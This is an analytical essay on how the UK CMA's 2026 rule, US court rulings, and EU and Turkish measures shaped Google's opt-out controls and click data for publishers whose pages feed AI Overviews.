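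Staff can also write down the options that the company rejected. The public knows about the code yellow and the publisher controls mainly because employees described them in emails and slides that later became evidence in court. Companies know that such records can become evidence, and in 2024 Judge Mehta criticized Google for how far it had gone to avoid leaving them. For example, its chat messages were deleted automatically after a day unless an employee chose to keep them.

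## What changed when regulators and courts stepped in?

For years, publishers asked Google for a way to stay in search without supplying its AI answers. Google's product staff considered several options in 2024 but recommended launching AI Overviews without one. Regulators can make refusal expensive, which neither publishers nor employees could do. The UK's CMA can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking its rules, or roughly $40 billion for Alphabet.

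If money drives Google's decisions, we would expect it to respond to a threat of that size by giving publishers a control that years of complaints didn't get them. We would also expect it to give them little beyond what the threat covers.

### The UK rule

The CMA proposed a rule on 28 January 2026. On 18 March, Google said it was developing a control that would let sites opt out of AI features in Search. The CMA imposed a binding version of its rule on 3 June and called it a "world first".

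The rule covers pages that Google's search crawler collects. Publishers can withhold these pages from grounding and training, including fine-tuning (further training an existing model for a particular job). This applies to AI features in Search and to Google's other AI products, such as Gemini. Google may not lower a site's ranking or change how its ordinary listing appears because the site has opted out.

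Google must also take reasonable steps to credit its sources clearly and accurately in AI answers, and give users a clear way to reach them. Publishers get figures for how often their links appear in AI features and how many people click. Google must also mark visits from those features, so that the pool shop can see whether these visitors buy anything.

Most of the duties took effect on 3 December 2026, but Google has until 3 March 2027 to let publishers withhold individual pages. It made the basic control available worldwide on 31 August, according to *Publishers wait for click data before testing Google's AI opt-out* (Abu-Fadel, 2026).

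Google did more than the rule required. The rule protects publishers in any country, but only in answers shown to people in the UK. An American site could have used it to stay out of Overviews shown to British users while Google kept using its pages in the US.

### The red line, two years later

In 2024, Google's staff put a "hard red line" label on an option that would have let publishers keep their pages from being used to ground AI answers. The UK rule requires that option. It also lets publishers keep their pages out of fine-tuning, control how single pages are used, and get click data.

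Several of Google's practical objections weakened during the consultation. Google first argued that page-by-page control would mean constantly recrawling sites, at a high cost to itself and publishers. It later told the CMA that it could build this control if it had nine months. Google also confirmed that it could keep withheld pages out of future fine-tuning of the models used only for AI answers, and didn't expect to need an additional control to do so. These obstacles seem to have been more about cost and preference than engineering.

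Publishers still didn't get everything they wanted.

| What publishers asked for | Google's objection | Did the CMA require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Control over single pages | Costly, and confusing for users | Yes, by 3 March 2027 |
| Control over fine-tuning | Unrelated to lost traffic, and could make it harder to rank the withheld pages | Yes |
| Separate switches for AI Overviews and AI Mode | Search is one integrated product | No |
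| Separate click data for each feature | People move between the two, so the figures would be unstable | No |
| Separate crawlers for search and AI | Very costly, with no benefit over better controls | No |

The CMA thought separate crawlers would work about as well as better controls but cost more. Microsoft, which competes with Google in search, also told the CMA that separating the crawlers would be disproportionate.

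Google's argument about free-riding deserves more weight than its arguments about cost. Outside Search, a single control, Google-Extended, covers both training and grounding. Google said splitting it would let publishers allow grounding, which brings them visitors, while refusing the training that makes AI products possible. The CMA left the control unchanged. A rule that let each side take without giving would be no more stable than the old one, so publishers would not answer Google's argument by replying that Google had been free-riding on them for years.

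The rule also has a gap, because Google may still use withheld pages that it finds in open-source datasets, which anyone can download. Publishers objected that some of these datasets may not be legal. The CMA replied that it was concerned with what Google gains from its search crawler, and that Google's rivals can use the same datasets.

### Would Google have moved anyway?

The timing suggests that the CMA had a large influence. Google offered no such control for almost two years after launching AI Overviews, then announced one seven weeks after the CMA proposed to require it.

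But Google also faced pressure from outside the CMA. The European Commission had opened its own inquiry in December 2025, and American publishers had lawsuits pending. Google might have concluded that some regulator would soon force the change and decided to design the control itself. That would still be a response to regulation, but not specifically to the British rule.

The click data is a cleaner test because the control already existed and only the figures were missing. On 3 June, the day the CMA imposed its rule, Google launched reports showing site owners how often their links appeared in AI features, but not how often people clicked them. Southern (2026) reported in *Google Says No AI Click Reporting News Yet, Ahead Of UK Deadline* that Google still had nothing to announce on 2 November. Google released the click data on 1 December, two days before the deadline. Publishers had wanted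 these figures all along, so the timing is hard to explain without the rule.

Google nevertheless did more than the CMA required. Schwartz (2026), in *New Google Search Console Generative AI Click, Query & Impression Share Data*, reports that Google gives site owners everywhere click data and has added "query groups", which show the topics people were asking about when a site appeared. News organizations had asked the CMA for this kind of information, but the CMA hadn't required Google to provide it.

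Self-interest could explain this generosity. One worldwide system may be cheaper to run than a separate British one, and a control that already exists everywhere leaves other regulators less to demand. Still, anyone who predicted bare compliance would have been wrong about both the clicks and the control.

Google hasn't offered separate switches for AI Overviews and AI Mode, or separate crawlers, and the CMA required neither. These omissions fit the incentive argument better than what Google has offered.

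### Why publishers are holding off

There is no public count of publishers that have opted out. Google must include data on the use of each control in its compliance reports to the CMA, and the CMA expects to make Google publish at least a summary.

Available accounts suggest that few large publishers have tried it. Abu-Fadel reports that Chris Dicker, whose company owns the review site Trusted Reviews, said "everyone is holding off" until they know how many clicks they would lose. The figures arrived just after Black Friday, during the shopping season, when a review site has the most to lose from an experiment.

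Zyppy tested opting out of Google's AI features in September and estimated that they had supplied about 21% of its Google clicks, Southern reported. To break even, such a site would need about 27% more clicks on its ordinary listings (21 ÷ 79), which it can't count on if it opts out alone. If every site on a subject opted out, Google would have no current material for its AI answers, and clicks on ordinary links would probably recover. Publishers might therefore all gain from opting out together, but each has good reason not to go first.

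The lack of separate switches makes this worse, because a publisher can't stay in AI Overviews and leave AI Mode. David Buttle, founder of SPUR, the publishers' coalition on AI standards, pointed out that the same control also affects the summaries in Google's Discover feed.

Google can also make opting out more harmful to sites by changing what an Overview contains. In July, it began placing Top Stories, its carousel of news articles, inside some Overviews, and Southern (2026) warned in *AI Opt-Out May Cost Sites A Google Top Stories Spot* that sites opting out might lose their place there. The CMA's ban on penalties covers results outside the AI features. Because Google decides what appears in an Overview, it can move a valuable position there from the ordinary results, and a site that has opted out can lose that position without Google breaking the ban.

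Buttle thinks Google's aim is to send publishers just enough traffic that they don't opt out, without paying them. Google has made the links in its AI answers more prominent and added carousels of recent articles. Those changes may be part of such a strategy, but publishers had also been asking for them. An opt-out control that hardly any websites use can still improve how Google treats them, if Google has to worry that more of them will start using it.

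### Deals that depend on staying in

Google began piloting paid AI partnerships with a few news publishers in December 2025. Tobitt (2026), in *'Travesty' if publishers don't take up chance to opt out*, relays a New York Post report that Google had threatened to exclude publishers from these deals if they opted out of AI Overviews.

A company that pays for AI rights will naturally expect the publisher not to withhold them. The condition is more troubling if Google pays for one use, such as a feature in Google News, and requires the publisher to allow another. The terms are private, so outsiders can't tell which is the case.

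Deals between Google and publishers make it harder to judge whether the UK rule is working. The CMA plans to treat new deals as a sign that publishers have gained bargaining power. But if a deal pays large publishers not to opt out, Google also avoids losing the sites whose withdrawal would hurt it most. Small sites could still opt out, but that would have little effect on Google.

The CMA based its rule partly on a power to stop Google from "requiring or incentivising" publishers to use its AI services alongside ordinary search. A payment that depends on staying in AI Overviews looks a lot like an incentive, so the reported deals could be an early test of how strictly the CMA interprets its rule.

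Some respondents to the consultation had predicted that a right to refuse would achieve little by itself. Todd Davies and Spencer Cohen pointed to the European copyright directive, which gave publishers a right to refuse or charge, and argued that Google's stronger bargaining position had undermined it. In an earlier example, German publishers gave Google a free license after losing traffic. The CMA has left payment terms for later and says it will bring that work forward if needed. Its cost-benefit estimate assumed no benefits in the first year, so the lack of visible results by December doesn't show that the rule has failed.

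### What the click figures can show

Google says its AI features send "billions of clicks to the web every week". It also says that half of the sites appearing in these features every day get a higher click rate from them than from Search overall.

If half the sites do better and half don't, the typical site sees little difference. In *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here's what I found* (2026), Steven Wilson-Beales, who advises publishers on search, looked at the new reports for a group of sites. Most of them did not have the higher click rate. AI impressions rose at every site between the two periods he compared, while click rates fell at most of them. He warns that his sites aren't a fair sample of the web.

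A site could have a higher click rate from an AI feature than from Search overall and still lose visitors. Suppose 1,000 people search for something on which the pool shop ranks well, and without an Overview 60 of them click its link. With an Overview, only 30 click the ordinary link. Another 100 of the searchers see a link to the shop in the Overview, and five of them click it. The shop's click rate is 5% from the AI feature and 3.5% from Search overall, but it gets 35 visitors instead of 60.

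Google's reports include the 5% and 3.5% figures, but not the 60 visitors the shop would have had. The rule therefore helps a publisher decide whether to opt out, but it doesn't reveal how much traffic AI answers have taken.

### American courts

Courts in the United States have dealt with the same complaint and given publishers much less. In the search case, Judge Mehta's remedies of September 2025 restricted exclusive contracts and made Google share some search data with rivals, but let it keep Chrome. He refused to order an opt-out for publishers because none had testified.

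Publishers also brought their own cases. In 2026, a federal court dismissed one by Helena World Chronicle, which owns local newspapers in Arkansas. On 30 September, Mehta dismissed two more, by the education company Chegg and by Penske, the owner of Rolling Stone and Variety. Rao (2026), in *Are AI Overviews killing websites?*, calls the September dismissals the publishers' second major setback of the year.

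The publishers relied on two main theories. One was tying, in which a company with power over one product makes people take a second product to get the first. Tying requires two separate products, and the publishers failed to establish that AI Overviews were separate from Search. Google made much the same argument in London, where it resisted separate switches for each feature by telling the CMA that Search is an integrated product.

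The other theory was reciprocal dealing, in which a company uses its power in one exchange to force the other side into a second. Penske argued that Google sends visitors only to sites that also supply text for its AI. Reciprocal dealing requires an agreement, and Mehta found only an "expectation". Schwartz (2026) explains in *Google AI Overview Lawsuit Dismissed* that Penske had not shown that Google ever formally agreed to trade any amount of traffic for Penske's articles. Google could change the terms of the old exchange whenever it liked because they were informal, and that informality also protected it when publishers sued over the change.

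Campbell (2026), in *Judge dismisses lawsuits claiming Google's AI Overviews siphon web traffic*, writes that Google may have a monopoly in search, but neither Chegg nor Penske made a compelling case that it was using that monopoly against them. Judge Mehta dismissed their legal claims without deciding how many visitors they had lost, so the rulings don't establish that AI Overviews are harmless.

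The US and UK differ here more because of their legal systems than because of the evidence about Google. In an American court, a plaintiff must fit the harm into an established offense. The CMA had already designated Google, so it could set terms for the future without proving wrongdoing. It could also demand information from Google, while the publishers had to plead their cases without most of Google's records.

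American publishers now have the control and click data provided by the British remedy, although their own courts gave them neither. Google extended both worldwide, so they have had the control since August and the click data since 1 December. They have no order to rely on if Google withdraws them.

Judge Leonie Brinkema decided the remedies in the advertising technology case in September 2026. Vaheesan wrote that the remedies in the Google cases turned landmark verdicts into a whimper. The advertising case concerns what websites earn from each visitor, and higher earnings per visitor can offset a loss of visitors. Google's exchange has typically kept about 20% of what advertisers pay. If a site sells all its ads there, gets all its visitors from Google and loses 16% of them (the average loss implied by Agarwal and Sen's experiment), its income from each original dollar of advertising falls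 from 80 cents to 67. If competition between exchanges cut the fee to 10%, the site would earn almost 76 cents, recovering about two-thirds of the loss. A strong remedy in the advertising case could therefore have helped some publishers more than an opt-out they are afraid to use.

The search case is also still open. Google has appealed the monopoly finding, the government wants stronger remedies, and both sides asked the appeals court to hear argument from 9 December. If Google wins its appeal, it will be harder for publishers to argue that its power over searchers gives it power over publishers.

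### The European Union and Turkey

On 9 December 2025, the European Commission opened an inquiry into whether Google imposes unfair terms on publishers by using their content for AI without adequate payment or a real chance to refuse. It is also examining whether Google gives itself better access to that content than rival AI developers get. The Commission has sent publishers a questionnaire, and their answers may provide the kind of evidence Mehta found missing. EU competition inquiries have no fixed deadline and often take years.

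In July 2026, the Commission also ordered Google to share search data with rivals under the Digital Markets Act. The data could help competitors build better search engines and AI assistants, giving users more choice. Websites might gain if a rival sent them more visitors or paid for content. But a rival can also use the data to write better answers of its own. If several companies then draw on the same pages, each has less reason to limit its use of them to protect the web. A remedy for concentration in search could therefore leave publishers losing visitors to more AI platforms.

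Turkey's competition board has gone furthest on payment. On 8 October 2026, it adopted interim measures that bind Google during a full investigation, and it announced them on 2 November. Google must let news publishers decide on AI use of their content without affecting their visibility elsewhere in its services. It must not discriminate among publishers, and its terms must reflect the economic value of their content, according to *Turkey forces Google to let news sites exit AI Overviews* (Rijo, 2026).

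The first of these duties added less than it seems to, because Google had offered its worldwide control five weeks earlier. The duty to reflect economic value is new and goes beyond the UK rule, but the board announced no deadline, technical method or way to calculate that value. In Google's 2025 experiment, removing European news had no measurable effect on search advertising income, so the company's opening offer might be low. A publisher would base its asking price on the cost of reporting the news or on the visitors it has lost.

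The Turkish order also covers only news publishers. In its preliminary inquiry, the board had asked about harm to "other content creators" and rival chatbots too, so the full investigation could reach further. For now, Turkish newspapers have a claim to be paid for their articles, but other businesses, such as pool shops, have only the control that Google chose to offer them.
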